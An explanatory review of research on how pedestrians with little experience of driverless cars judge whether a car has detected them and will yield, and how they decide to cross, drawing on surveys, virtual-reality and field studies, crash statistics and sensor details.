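# How pedestrians with little experience of driverless cars judge what the cars will do, and how they cross

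## What a pedestrian must judge when a driverless car approaches

Driverless cars now carry paying passengers on ordinary city streets. A computer steers, brakes and accelerates, using data from sensors. For about a decade, psychologists and traffic engineers have studied how pedestrians deal with these cars, mostly when crossing roads where no traffic light determines who goes first.

A woman waits at the kerb of a two-lane street, at a marked crossing without signals. A car 40 metres away is coming towards her at 50 kilometres an hour, and she can see that the driver's seat is empty. She has to judge whether the car has detected her and whether it is stopping. At its present speed it would reach the crossing in just under three seconds, so she has to make both judgements almost at once. If the car stops, she also has to judge when it will go again, because she needs several seconds to cross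 and will spend some of them directly in front of it.

Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025) write in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* that a pedestrian needs to feel confident that the car will detect them, recognise that they intend to cross, stop, and stay stopped until they reach the far side. Engineers treat detecting a person and predicting that the person will step off the kerb as separate problems. A failure at either looks the same to a pedestrian on the kerb, who in practice makes a single judgement about whether the car has detected them.

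### What a human driver supplies

Motamedi and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that when a car has a human driver, pedestrians usually judge its movement first. They look at changes in speed, the car's distance, the style of driving and the space between vehicles. They then look for eye contact or a hand wave to confirm their judgement, especially when the movement is ambiguous. Some follow other pedestrians instead. The importance of this copying is hard to establish, because two people who step off the kerb together may be reacting to each other or to the same braking car.

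*Vulnerable road users and the coming wave of automated vehicles* (Tabone, de Winter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes implicit from explicit communication. Implicit communication is an action that also serves as a signal, such as braking, which slows the car and lets pedestrians see it slowing. Explicit communication only signals, as a driver's wave does. Without a driver, a car still communicates implicitly, but pedestrians lose the driver's gestures. Tabone and colleagues interviewed sixteen specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), who expected implicit communication to stay dominant even if cars acquired displays to replace those gestures.

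The absence of a driver affects some of a pedestrian's judgements more than others. She can tell a lot from the car's movement about whether it is stopping. Movement is a poorer guide to whether the car has detected her, because a car that slows may be about to turn, and a car that holds its speed at 40 metres may have detected her and not need to brake yet. A driver's glance used to help with this, although a driver can look straight at someone and fail to register them. The absence of a driver matters most for judging when a stopped car will go again, because she has almost no movement to go on, and a driver's nod or wave was the best sign that the car would stay put.

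Pedestrians can't always rely on cues from the person in the driver's seat. Companies test driverless cars with a trained specialist at the wheel who may not be driving at the time, so a pedestrian who makes eye contact with the specialist learns little about what the car will do.

### Terms

An automated vehicle (AV) does all the driving itself within set conditions, such as inside a mapped part of a city in reasonable weather. This corresponds to Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. The driver-assistance systems sold to consumers are mostly Level 2 and need an attentive human throughout, so they don't count as AVs. Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere in any conditions, does not exist yet, so the people Motamedi and colleagues asked about Level 5 cars had never encountered one. An AV is "driverless" when nobody sits at the controls, and a robotaxi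 is a driverless car that carries paying passengers on public roads. Usage varies in the literature, and Tabone and colleagues use "automated" only for vehicles that still need a human at certain points.

Yielding means slowing or stopping so that a pedestrian can cross first. A motion cue is any information from the vehicle's movement, such as its speed, distance, braking or stopping place. An external display is a light, symbol, text or sound on the outside of an AV that signals its state or what it is about to do to other road users. Researchers call this an external human-machine interface (eHMI).

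The gap is the time or distance between the pedestrian and the approaching car when she decides whether to cross. A car forty metres away arrives in 2.9 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour and in 4.8 seconds at 30. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2024), in *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, report that people were less willing to cross in front of slower cars. This is probably because people judge the gap partly by distance, and for the same gap in seconds a slower car is closer.

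Exposure is how often a person has met, watched or ridden in an AV. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the vehicle to behave safely when a mistake could injure them. Researchers do not all measure trust the same way. Motamedi and colleagues, for example, included how comfortable respondents would feel about crossing, or a loved one crossing, in front of the car. Over-trust is relying on the vehicle or its display more than its real performance warrants, as when someone steps out before the car shows any sign of slowing because she assumes such cars always stop. Perceived danger is how likely and how serious a collision feels to the pedestrian, whatever the real risk. It often falls as trust rises, but a person can be fairly sure that a car will stop and still find its approach frightening.

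### How researchers test these judgements

Seven methods recur in the literature:

- In a questionnaire, people read or watch a description of an AV and rate how far they agree with statements about crossing in front of one.
- In a video study, they watch filmed or animated approaches and report what they think the car will do, or when they would cross.
- In virtual reality, a headset places them at the kerb of a simulated street, where they can often walk across.
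- A projection-room simulator, or CAVE, shows the street on screens around them, so that they can still see their own body.
- In a hidden-driver study, also called Wizard-of-Oz, a concealed person drives a car that looks driverless.
- On a test track, participants face a real vehicle on a road closed to other traffic.
- In street observation, researchers watch or film people who meet AVs in the course of an ordinary day.

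In the questionnaire by Motamedi and colleagues, 212 respondents watched a two-minute video about Level 5 cars, had to pass attention checks, and then rated 33 statements. This method quickly collects expectations from many people, but it records only what they say they would do at a kerb, which may differ from what they do when a car is coming.

Simulation comes closer to real behaviour. Tran and colleagues found 31 virtual-reality studies published between 2010 and 2020, all using headsets. They explain that testing a working prototype on a real road is expensive, that rules required a test driver on board, and that participants could get hurt. In a headset, researchers can also repeat the same approach exactly. People walk at about their normal speed there, but they judge traffic less realistically. They take more risks because there is no real danger, overestimate vehicle speeds, and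 accept crossings that leave less time before the car would reach them. Headsets with a narrow field of view or low resolution also make it harder to spot a car and estimate its distance. A finding that people crossed sooner with one design than with another may well hold despite these distortions, but the exact moment at which they crossed should be treated with more caution.

All 31 studies used a crossing without traffic lights, and in 29 of them a single pedestrian dealt with a single car. None put several pedestrians in front of the same car, so the studies provide almost no evidence about the habit of following others. In five studies the car gave way on every trial. Tran and colleagues relay a concern that participants in such studies may come to expect the car always to stop and step straight out. Someone who has watched a simulated driverless car yield twenty times in half an hour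 is no longer a newcomer, so her last crossing is weak evidence of how people behave on a first encounter.

Studies that use hidden-driver cars or street observation avoid the problems of headsets but have others. Passers-by do not know they are in a study, so their behaviour is genuine, but researchers cannot easily ask them what they noticed or whether they saw the empty seat. The hidden driver also drives like a human, so hidden-driver cars are better for studying how pedestrians react to the empty seat than how they react to an AV's braking.

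### Who has met a driverless car by late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest driverless car service in the United States. Its rivals Tesla and Zoox operated on a smaller scale when the Miami Herald compared them in 2026. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless Waymo rides in November 2026, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gives 13 operating areas, citing the company. Waymo has paused all freeway rides since California barred its driverless cars from freeways that month. Pedestrians do not cross freeways, so the pause changes little for them. On other streets, Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

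Half a million rides a week is only about one for every 600 or 700 residents of the United States, so the average person encounters few driverless cars. The cars are also concentrated in certain cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each area: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, against about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver. Someone who walks to work in San Francisco may pass several in a morning, while a pedestrian in Denver could go weeks without seeing one, and most American towns have none.

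Service is also new in many of the places that have it. Waymo opened its app to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa only on 14 October 2026 (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company plans to expand to 15 more American cities, as well as London and Tokyo. In Germany, Waymo was only about to start mapping a city's streets in August, with specialist drivers at the wheel (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). The main exception to this American pattern is China, where Baidu and other firms have run driverless taxis in several cities.

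Research participants tend to have little experience of driverless cars. Motamedi and colleagues recruited through research contacts, social media, conference materials and professional discussion boards, which probably favoured people interested in the subject. Their respondents still rated their experience of fully self-driving cars at an average of 1.67 on a five-point scale.

### Real risk and perceived danger

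How dangerous driverless cars feel to a pedestrian at the kerb can differ from how dangerous they are. The best independent figure for the actual danger comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places.

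The comparison depends heavily on which crashes count as "police-reportable". Companies have had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal regulator, while human drivers leave around half of all crashes unreported. The IIHS researchers therefore judged which crashes in the companies' reports for 2021 to 2024 an ordinary person would have reported to the police. For example, they counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They kept about 22% of 736 crashes. For Waymo's cars in driverless operation, that left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or about one every 780,000 miles.

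The result has other limits. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can work out a comparable rate for the other companies. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The data also end before Waymo reached most of its current cities. The 68% reduction covers crashes of every kind, but Sataua reports a company figure of 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

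A pedestrian can't learn from a safety statistic averaged over millions of miles what one car will do in the next three seconds. She judges the danger from the short gap, the empty driver's seat and whatever she has heard about driverless cars. In November 2026, for example, she may have heard that California's motor vehicle department had called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" after its cars drove into closed construction zones. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the news could still make her warier on a street where the freeway problem does not arise. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that people look for robots to be better than humans, and that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" as they spread.

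Pedestrians can also underestimate the risk. Someone who is reassured by the good crash figures and steps out two seconds ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour is in serious danger, because the car still needs distance to brake, whatever its software. The figures also depend on how pedestrians behaved between 2021 and 2024. If pedestrians came to trust the cars enough to accept much shorter gaps, the crash rate could rise even if the cars stayed the same.

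## What people with little experience believe and fear

Most people form an opinion of driverless cars before they stand in front of one, based on news reports, friends who have ridden in a robotaxi, and what they already know about computers and traffic. Opinion polls, studies using imagined or filmed crossings, and encounters with simulated or real vehicles give conflicting results about what these people expect.

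### What opinion polls measure

Polls of Londoners show what people think of driverless cars before they have experience of them, because no company yet runs a commercial robotaxi service in the United Kingdom. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that in November 2026 most Londoners felt uncomfortable about the cars but tended to believe they would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. The London Assembly's *YouGov survey finds opposition to the introduction of autonomous passenger vehicles* describes an earlier poll of more than 1,000 Londoners. According to the London Datastore, the city's public data site, 42% opposed the introduction of driverless taxis and 29% supported it. Their main concerns were the cars' ability to respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies (48%), road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%).

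"Road danger" is the closest of these to a pedestrian's worry, but it could also mean danger to passengers or other drivers. Many polls leave out pedestrians. YouGov's twice-yearly tracker, *How safe Brits say they would feel in a driverless car*, asks people to imagine being a passenger on a main road in a big city. When YouGov asked 1,000 British adults about driverless taxis, 79% had little or no trust in them and 59% would not feel comfortable riding in one under any circumstances. A passenger gives up control for the whole journey, while a pedestrian who distrusts an approaching car can let it pass, so someone who would never get into a robotaxi may still cross in front of one without much thought.

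In Pittsburgh, where companies have long tested AVs, the city's transport department surveyed more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists between March and June 2021. Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, reanalysed their answers and found that people who knew more about the technology thought AVs were safer. Among car owners, the 66 who were not at all familiar with it gave AVs an average safety rating of 2.83 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.55 among the 284 who were somewhat familiar, 3.94 among the mostly familiar and 4.02 among the extremely familiar.

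Bedekar's closest comparison between people with more and less exposure to AVs concerns cycling. In every age group, people with what he calls shared cycling experience rated AVs as safer than people without it. He suggests that more contact with AVs may be the reason, but the difference could also arise because people who already liked the technology were less inclined to avoid the cars. Men and younger people reported more encounters with AVs and more familiarity with technology, so the effect of exposure is hard to separate from those of age and sex. His predictions of individual safety ratings from people's background and circumstances were typically off by about 1.1 points, a large error on a five-point scale.

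### Fear in an imagined crossing

For *Assessing Pedestrians’ Perceptions and Willingness to Interact with Autonomous Vehicles*, Winter, Rice and colleagues (2019) recruited 4,819 people for five studies through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the basic version, participants imagined standing at a four-way junction without traffic lights, where a car had stopped at the stop sign and both they and the car needed to cross. Half read that the car had a licensed human driver and half that it was driverless. They then rated seven statements about their willingness to cross, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

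The first study had 791 participants from the United States and India. Americans were much less willing to cross in front of a driverless car than in front of one with a human driver, and American women were the least willing. Among Indians, the type of driver made almost no difference. The researchers dropped India from the later studies, so the contrast between the countries comes from one sample of people who do online tasks for money. The American result appeared again in two further studies, of 396 and 408 people, where the type of driver accounted for about 8% of the variation in answers that participants' sex did not explain.

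Winter and colleagues tested whether emotion explained this reluctance. In the study with 408 people, participants looked at six photographed faces showing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and rated how strongly they felt each emotion as they imagined the crossing. People who read about a driverless car reported more fear, and those who reported more fear were less willing to cross. Fear accounted for part of the reluctance in both sexes, and happiness about the human driver also accounted for part of it in women. The researchers randomly assigned the type of driver but did not assign how afraid people felt. Participants rated their feelings and willingness in the same short questionnaire, so some who did not want to cross may have reported fear to match.

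In the fifth study, feelings and attitudes predicted answers better than demographics did. Fear and wariness of new technology were associated with less willingness, while familiarity with driverless cars and thinking they were fun were associated with more. Age, sex and ethnicity dropped out of the statistical model once these feelings and attitudes were included. The model explained 64% of the variation, and its predictions for a new sample correlated at 0.76 with people's actual answers. Although impressive, this shows only that some answers on a form predict others on the same form.

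When 398 Americans saw a picture of a stopped driverless car with no external display, their average willingness to cross was 0.00, the middle of the scale. Because the imagined car had already stopped, their hesitation must have come from something other than doubt that it would stop, perhaps doubt about when it would move again.

### The effect of the label alone

Driverless cars often look and drive differently from other cars, so a pedestrian who dislikes an encounter with one may be reacting to its braking or its roof sensors. *Autonomy bias* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024) removed these differences by showing participants only human-driven cars and falsely describing some as self-driving. In the survey, 1,133 residents of British Columbia, Canada, watched eight short clips of pedestrians meeting cars at crossings without signals in Vancouver. The survey described the cars in a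 random four of the clips as self-driving, with a new selection for each participant, so some people rated a clip as an encounter with a self-driving car and others rated the same clip as an ordinary encounter.

The deception worked well. Before the researchers revealed it, only eight people wrote that they had seen through it. Afterwards, 102 said they had not been fooled, but 60 of them had already reported differences in how the "self-driving" and ordinary cars behaved. Gill and colleagues excluded the other 42.

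One study expressed the effect of calling a car self-driving in seconds of passing time, which is the time between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. Each extra second raised the average rating of the pedestrian's comfort by 1.12 points on a scale from −10 to 10, while calling the car self-driving lowered it by 0.45 points. A self-driving car would therefore have to leave pedestrians about 0.4 seconds more than a human-driven one to get the same comfort rating. The equivalent was only 0.11 seconds for safety and 0.25 for whether the car had yielded adequately. The same research group had earlier found that human-driven cars needed to leave 1.2 seconds more than bicycles did.

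People varied widely around the average. Gill and colleagues classed 41% of the population as biased against self-driving cars by more than a second, 34% as biased in their favour by more than a second, and 25% as roughly neutral. They calculated that the cars would have to leave an extra 3.7 seconds for 85% of people to be as comfortable with them as with a human driver.

These individual figures are much less certain than the average. Each person rated only eight clips, and the typical margin of error in one person's estimate was nearly as large as the spread between people. Some of those classed as biased were probably neutral raters who happened to see more alarming clips under one label. A rough correction for this noise reduces the 3.7 seconds to about 2.5. No clip had a passing time above four seconds, so the study did not test whether another three or four seconds would reassure a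 sceptic. Participants were also judging somebody else's crossing and might react more strongly to their own.

Before participants saw the clips, the survey defined self-driving vehicles as ones that carry out all driving tasks, including "yielding at crosswalks". Taken literally, this told participants that the car would give way. Without the definition, the average bias might have been more negative.

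### More intention to cross, or less

*Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles* (2022) reports an Australian questionnaire in which 493 people rated their intention to cross in risky scenarios. In some of these, they were more inclined to cross in front of a fully automated vehicle than a human-driven one, whereas the results above would suggest slightly more hesitation in front of a driverless car. Respondents who trusted the vehicles more also had a stronger intention to cross.

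*Will pedestrians cross the road before an automated vehicle?* (Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at the University of Leeds in which twenty British people aged 18 to 33 wore headsets and stood beside a simulated one-way street, which they had to walk to cross. Two cars approached at 30 kilometres an hour, one behind the other, and participants could cross between them if they felt safe. The second car followed 3.5 or 5.5 seconds after the first and stopped in half the trials. Its driver looked straight ahead, looked at a phone or was missing. Most participants completed 108 trials.

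Everyone crossed when the second car stopped. When it kept going, the size of the gap mattered most, and the odds of crossing in the short gap were about a twelfth of those in the long one. Neither the driver's state (attentive, distracted or absent) nor participants' trust in AVs, rated on a seven-point scale, made a significant difference to the decision.

After the trials, twelve of the twenty said they had felt they were dealing with AVs. Their odds of crossing in front of a car that did not stop were 42% lower than those of the other eight. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but it doesn't fit the paper's own estimates.) The twelve were no safer when they did cross. They hesitated about a quarter of a second longer before setting off, which used up part of the gap, took half a second longer to reach the other side, and left a smaller margin between themselves and the car.

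Participants felt much safer crossing in front of an attentive driver than a distracted driver or no driver, but they crossed about as readily in all three conditions. On a scale where 7 was the safest, they rated crossing at 5.69 with an attentive driver, 3.98 with no driver and 3.02 with a distracted one. One reason they crossed as readily may be that they could not see the driver in time. On average, they could make out whether anyone was in the seat at 34 metres, even though the researchers had removed the car's windows to prevent reflections. A car covers that distance in 4.1 seconds at 30 kilometres an hour, so in the longer gap people could begin crossing before they knew whether the seat was empty. At 50 kilometres an hour it would take under two and a half seconds.

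In July and August 2026, researchers in Chemnitz, Germany, had a real shuttle approach pedestrians on a university campus at different speeds, presenting it as automated, driven by a human on board or driven remotely. *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), a press release from the German science news service idw, reports that the mode had no significant influence on how people experienced the encounter. They generally found it safe and comfortable, slightly less so at higher speeds. These are initial results, and the release doesn't give the number of participants. A small study can easily miss a bias the size of the one in British Columbia, so the mode may still have had a weak influence. A companion study on braking did find substantial differences in how people perceived the encounter.

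### Why the results differ

The effect of having no driver seems to shrink as the encounter becomes more real. It was considerable when Americans read a description, small when Canadians watched film of real crossings, and undetectable in the Leeds crossing decisions and on the Chemnitz campus. People reading about a driverless car have little else to go on, so their answers depend mostly on the missing driver. Pedestrians facing an approaching car also pay attention to its speed and distance.

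Realism can't explain everything, because the Australians also answered a questionnaire and leaned the other way. What people picture when they hear "driverless" probably matters too. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite expectations in earlier research. Some pedestrians are anxious because the car cannot make eye contact or gesture to them, while others assume that it will always yield and so act more boldly. The scene described in a study may bring out one or the other. Winter and colleagues described a stopped car that also needed to go, which could make people think it might set off without warning. A risky crossing in front of traffic may instead bring to mind a computer that never gets distracted and always brakes. A person could hold both beliefs, trusting the car to stop for her but not to stay stopped. No study has yet put both scenes to the same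 people, so this explanation remains a guess.

The small sample weakens the Leeds result more than the others. Participants decided for themselves whether the cars were automated, so comparing twelve people with eight others mixes the effect of that belief with every other difference between them, including how cautious they already were. The finding on trust is similarly uncertain. The data are consistent with no effect, but also with a person three points higher on the seven-point scale having twice the odds of crossing. The finding that the car's movement outweighed the driver's presence is much more reliable, because every participant experienced every condition many times.

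Country might also matter. Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars, and the Leeds participants were all British. But people in British Columbia differed widely among themselves, even allowing for noise in the estimates, and a sample of twenty from almost anywhere could lean either way by chance. The Indian result is the clearest sign of a national difference, but it comes from a single online sample, so we can't tell whether Indian pedestrians really don't mind or Indian respondents answered the scale differently.

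The best estimate of the average effect is a slight reluctance to cross in front of a driverless car. It comes from Gill and colleagues, because they alone kept the car's behaviour identical, assigned the label at random and tested over a thousand people. An assessor should plan for this reluctance, but also for some newcomers to be bolder in front of a driverless car than in front of an ordinary one.

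### Why trust is a weak guide to crossing

Trust does have some influence. Ye and colleagues showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated trucks driving in convoy and asked when they would cross. Those who trusted the trucks more saw less danger in crossing, and people who saw less danger accepted shorter gaps. Perceived danger had the strongest influence on the decision, and trust affected the decision by changing how much danger people perceived. Like the Australian finding on trust, this result covers only what people said they would do.

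Whether pedestrians cross depends on the situation as well as on their trust in the car. Coventry University (2025) reports a study with Deakin University in Australia, in which 281 people judged crossings in front of AVs. They were more likely to cross when the vehicle was travelling uphill, when the weather was sunny, and when the vehicle was small and far away. These factors would matter just as much with a human driver. William Payre, one of the researchers, said of people's caution on steep roads, "It wasn't about the AV, it was about their own experience." The researchers also sorted participants by personality into risk-averse, resolute and indecisive pedestrians, and an indecisive person may hesitate however much she trusts the car.

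Trust also often makes no difference to whether people cross. If a car has plainly stopped, people cross whether or not they trust it, as all twenty did in Leeds. If it is two seconds away and not slowing, nearly everyone waits. Trust can affect the decision only when the gap is marginal or it is unclear what the car will do.

People also describe their attitudes inaccurately. In British Columbia, people's stated enthusiasm or anxiety about self-driving vehicles correlated at only 0.1 with their ratings of the clips labelled self-driving. Noise in the individual ratings lowers that figure, but even twice that correlation would be weak. Men and younger people said they were more enthusiastic, yet they judged the cars labelled self-driving more harshly. Gill and colleagues suggest that men may overstate their enthusiasm to make a good impression, or may hold a technology they trust to a higher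 standard.

The same mismatch appeared in an earlier hidden-driver experiment. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues report that pedestrians crossed no differently in front of a car that looked driverless, although most said afterwards that they had acted differently from normal. According to Gill and colleagues, only 40% of the participants had noticed any difference between the two kinds of car. The rest could not have reacted to a difference they hadn't noticed, whatever they thought of driverless cars.

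An assessor who has only a few minutes with each person would therefore learn more from questions about a particular approaching car than from a trust scale:

- **"Tell me when you would step out, and when it would be too late."** The assessor should ask this while the person watches a car approach at a known speed, and record the gap in seconds. The answer can then be set against the time she needs to cross.
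- **"What will the car do next?"** The person has to answer before the car does it, so that the assessor can count the wrong predictions. Expecting a car to stop when it drives on is the dangerous mistake. Waiting for a car that has already yielded costs only time.
- **"What would happen if you stepped out now?"** People who believe that a driverless car can always stop will give themselves away here, while a high trust score could mean this or something quite reasonable.
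- **"What made you decide?"** If she mentions only speed and distance, the missing driver may not have mattered to her. The assessor should ask whether she noticed the empty seat only after this, so as not to suggest the answer.
- **"How sure are you that you could get across?"** In Leeds, confidence in one's own ability to cross did predict crossing, modestly, where trust in the vehicle did not.
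- **"Have you ever crossed in front of one, and what did it do?"** Having read about driverless cars or ridden in one does not count as an answer. People who have crossed in front of several need separate analysis, because repeated encounters change trust.

It also helps to present the car in each approach as driverless to some people and as ordinary to others, as Gill and colleagues did. Otherwise, an assessor who finds that a third of newcomers misjudge a car cannot tell whether they would have misjudged any car that approached the same way.

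## Whether the car has detected the pedestrian

A driver's glance can show a pedestrian that he has noticed her, but a driverless car gives no similar sign when it detects her. Its sensors cover every direction at once, so no part of the car turns towards her, and a spinning sensor on the roof spins the same way whether or not anyone is there.

### From sensor to brake

A pedestrian makes one judgement about a process that takes the car four steps. Its sensors have to pick her up, and its software has to recognise her as a person, predict that she will cross and decide to yield.

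Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* gives a range of up to 300 metres in all directions for lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and says the cameras can identify pedestrians and stop signs more than 500 metres away. Radar adds the speed and direction of moving objects, including in rain and fog. Waymo (2024) claimed a range of up to 500 metres in all directions for its next set of 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radars, and Waymo (2026) announced in February that cars with this equipment would start driving with nobody at the wheel. These ranges are the manufacturer's own maximum figures. Cameras and lidar also need a clear line to the pedestrian, so if she steps out from behind a parked van, they may detect her only when she is already in the road.

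When a pedestrian is in range, some of the sensor data comes from her, but the software still has to classify that data as a person and keep doing so from one moment to the next. Zoox recalled its cars in May 2025 because this could fail. According to its filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), in rare cases a car that was stopped or barely moving could set off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it, well within range of its sensors.

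Most people near a road are not about to walk into it, so the software also has to estimate what a person will do next. Waymo (2022) explains that its software can track points on the body, mostly joints. Head direction often indicates where a person plans to go, and body direction shows where they are already heading. Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation* (2022) describes a hard case from San Francisco, where people waiting at a red light commonly stand on the very edge of the crosswalk. They look as if they might walk in front of the car, but may then cross behind it.

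A car may predict that a pedestrian wants to cross and still not stop, because deciding to yield takes a further calculation. *Pedestrian intent yielding* (Mneimneh, Dorsey and Yan, 2024), a Waymo patent, describes one method. According to its abstract, reproduced in longform.social's *Pedestrian Intent Yielding* (2025), a machine-learning model combines the predicted likelihood that someone will cross with information about that person and the car to score how likely it is that the car should yield. The patent doesn't show whether Waymo's cars use this method on the street.

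Companies also change how readily their cars give way. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo product director Chris Ludwick says the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because cars that are too passive become disruptive. What a pedestrian learned last year about how the cars treat her may therefore be out of date.

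If a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that has detected her but is not yielding, the car can still brake hard, provided it has enough distance, whereas a car that has not detected her won't brake for her at all. Even a car that has detected someone may not stop in time. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica detected a child and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, but still hit the child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo said that, by its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

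### Twenty seconds without a sign

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second), and its lidar detects a waiting pedestrian at the full 300 metres. If it brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 30 metres to stop (its speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate). It can therefore travel 270 metres, for about 20 seconds, before it has to brake. During that time it may look exactly like a car that has not detected her.

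| Distance at which the car detects her | Time before it must brake, at 30 mph | Time before it must brake, at 20 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 35 s | 54 s |
| 300 m | 20 s | 32 s |
| 200 m | 13 s | 21 s |
| 100 m | 5 s | 10 s |
| 50 m | 1.5 s | 4 s |

Few city streets have a clear view of 300 metres, so the lower rows are closer to what pedestrians usually encounter. A car may also slow down before it has to, and how people interpret its braking is a separate judgement.

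At 200 metres, a car with a human driver gives no sign either, because the pedestrian can't yet see the driver. In the Leeds experiment, people could tell whether anyone was in the driver's seat from 34 metres on average. A car going 20 miles an hour needs about 13 metres to stop, so a pedestrian could see the driver for a little over two seconds before the car had to brake. At 30 miles an hour, she would have about a third of a second. This estimate is rough, because people may see further on a real street than in a headset, and they have to be closer to see where a driver is looking than to see that he is there. But it suggests that pedestrians lose most from the driver's absence on slow streets, where they had time to exchange a look with him.

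A driverless car that gives no sign of having detected a pedestrian can seem threatening because of what the same behaviour would mean from a human driver. A driver who holds his speed and shows no sign of having noticed her is either inattentive or unwilling to stop, and she should stay where she is. A driverless car that detected her long ago but has no reason to brake yet gives the same impression. If she knows how late the car can brake and still stop in time, she may stay calm until it is about 30 metres away. If she doesn't, she may feel ignored for 20 seconds by a vehicle heavy enough to kill her.

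### What regular contact leaves unsettled

For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people who met driverless cars in the American cities where companies ran them. They spoke to each person by video for about 45 minutes and counted how many people raised each theme. They recruited most participants through an agency, seven on a Reddit forum about self-driving cars, and two more through those seven. They did not invite anyone who said they never encountered the cars. Of the participants who answered a question about how often they met the cars on foot, roughly three quarters did so at least once a week.

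| What participants said | Number of the 52 |
|---|---|
| They knew little about how to communicate with the car | 26 |
| They felt unsafe, or less safe than with a human driver | 25 |
| They felt safe, or safer than with a human driver | 20 |
| They were unsure whether the car had detected them | 20 |
| They were more cautious around the cars | 19 |
| They let the car pass before moving | 17 |
| They, or others they had seen, took advantage of the car, for example by cutting it off or stepping out on purpose to make it stop | 10 |

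Some pedestrians did not know whether a car could detect a wave or a honk, and one was unsure what the "bubble" on the roof was for. Thirty-one made eye contact with human drivers, and nine also tried to make eye contact with the driverless cars, sometimes when nobody was inside. One of them attributed this to habit: "It's probably the way I'm programmed." Thirty wanted the cars to show that they had detected the people around them.

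Nineteen people trusted the cars to recognise them and respond safely, and 19 did not. Some trusted the cars because they had ridden in them and found that they always stopped. One participant described the car as having "100 eyes" and never blinking. That is a fair description of the sensors, but a car with excellent sensors may still not yield.

People who distrusted the cars were more likely to be cautious, let them pass and keep their distance, while people who trusted them were more likely to take advantage of them. One participant described waiting until the last second to step off the kerb, because that was enough to make the car stop. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour and 15 metres away would have to brake at 6 metres per second squared to stop in time, twice the comfortable rate, even if it reacted instantly.

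These people were experienced, so uncertainty about detection does not end after the first few encounters, probably because encounters provide so little feedback. When a car stops, the pedestrian learns that it detected her, but not when. When it drives past, she can't tell whether it failed to detect her or predicted that she would wait. Even a bad experience may not change someone's mind. One participant said they no longer worried about crossing in front of the cars because the cars had stopped time and time again. Yet about a month before the interview, a turning car had not slowed down when the same person was jogging across a side street.

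The study has several weaknesses:

- The counts are mentions, and a count of 20 out of 52 does not mean that 38% of such people are unsure of being detected. Others may have felt unsure and not brought it up.
- People who volunteer for an interview about driverless cars probably have stronger views than their neighbours, and those from the Reddit forum may well have been enthusiasts. About four fifths of those who reported their education had a university degree.
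- The participants included drivers and cyclists, and Nordhoff and colleagues did not separate their answers from those of pedestrians. Some of the stories concern Teslas with a person in the driver's seat, which are not AVs.
- The researchers looked for links between a great many pairs of themes in a small sample, so some of the links they found are probably chance.
- They interviewed no newcomers. The study can't show how much of the uncertainty experience removes, only that a good deal of it remains.

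### A car that detects a pedestrian and drives on

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, tested Waymo's cars in December 2024 at a marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco. He took one step off the kerb, stopped, and waited to see if the approaching car would give way. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* reports that the cars stopped about three times in ten over more than 20 attempts, and that Fowler could not work out why. He tried it in heavy and light traffic, with two people crossing, and with one foot out, but none of these made the cars stop every time. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Fowler recorded more than a dozen cars failing to yield in one week.

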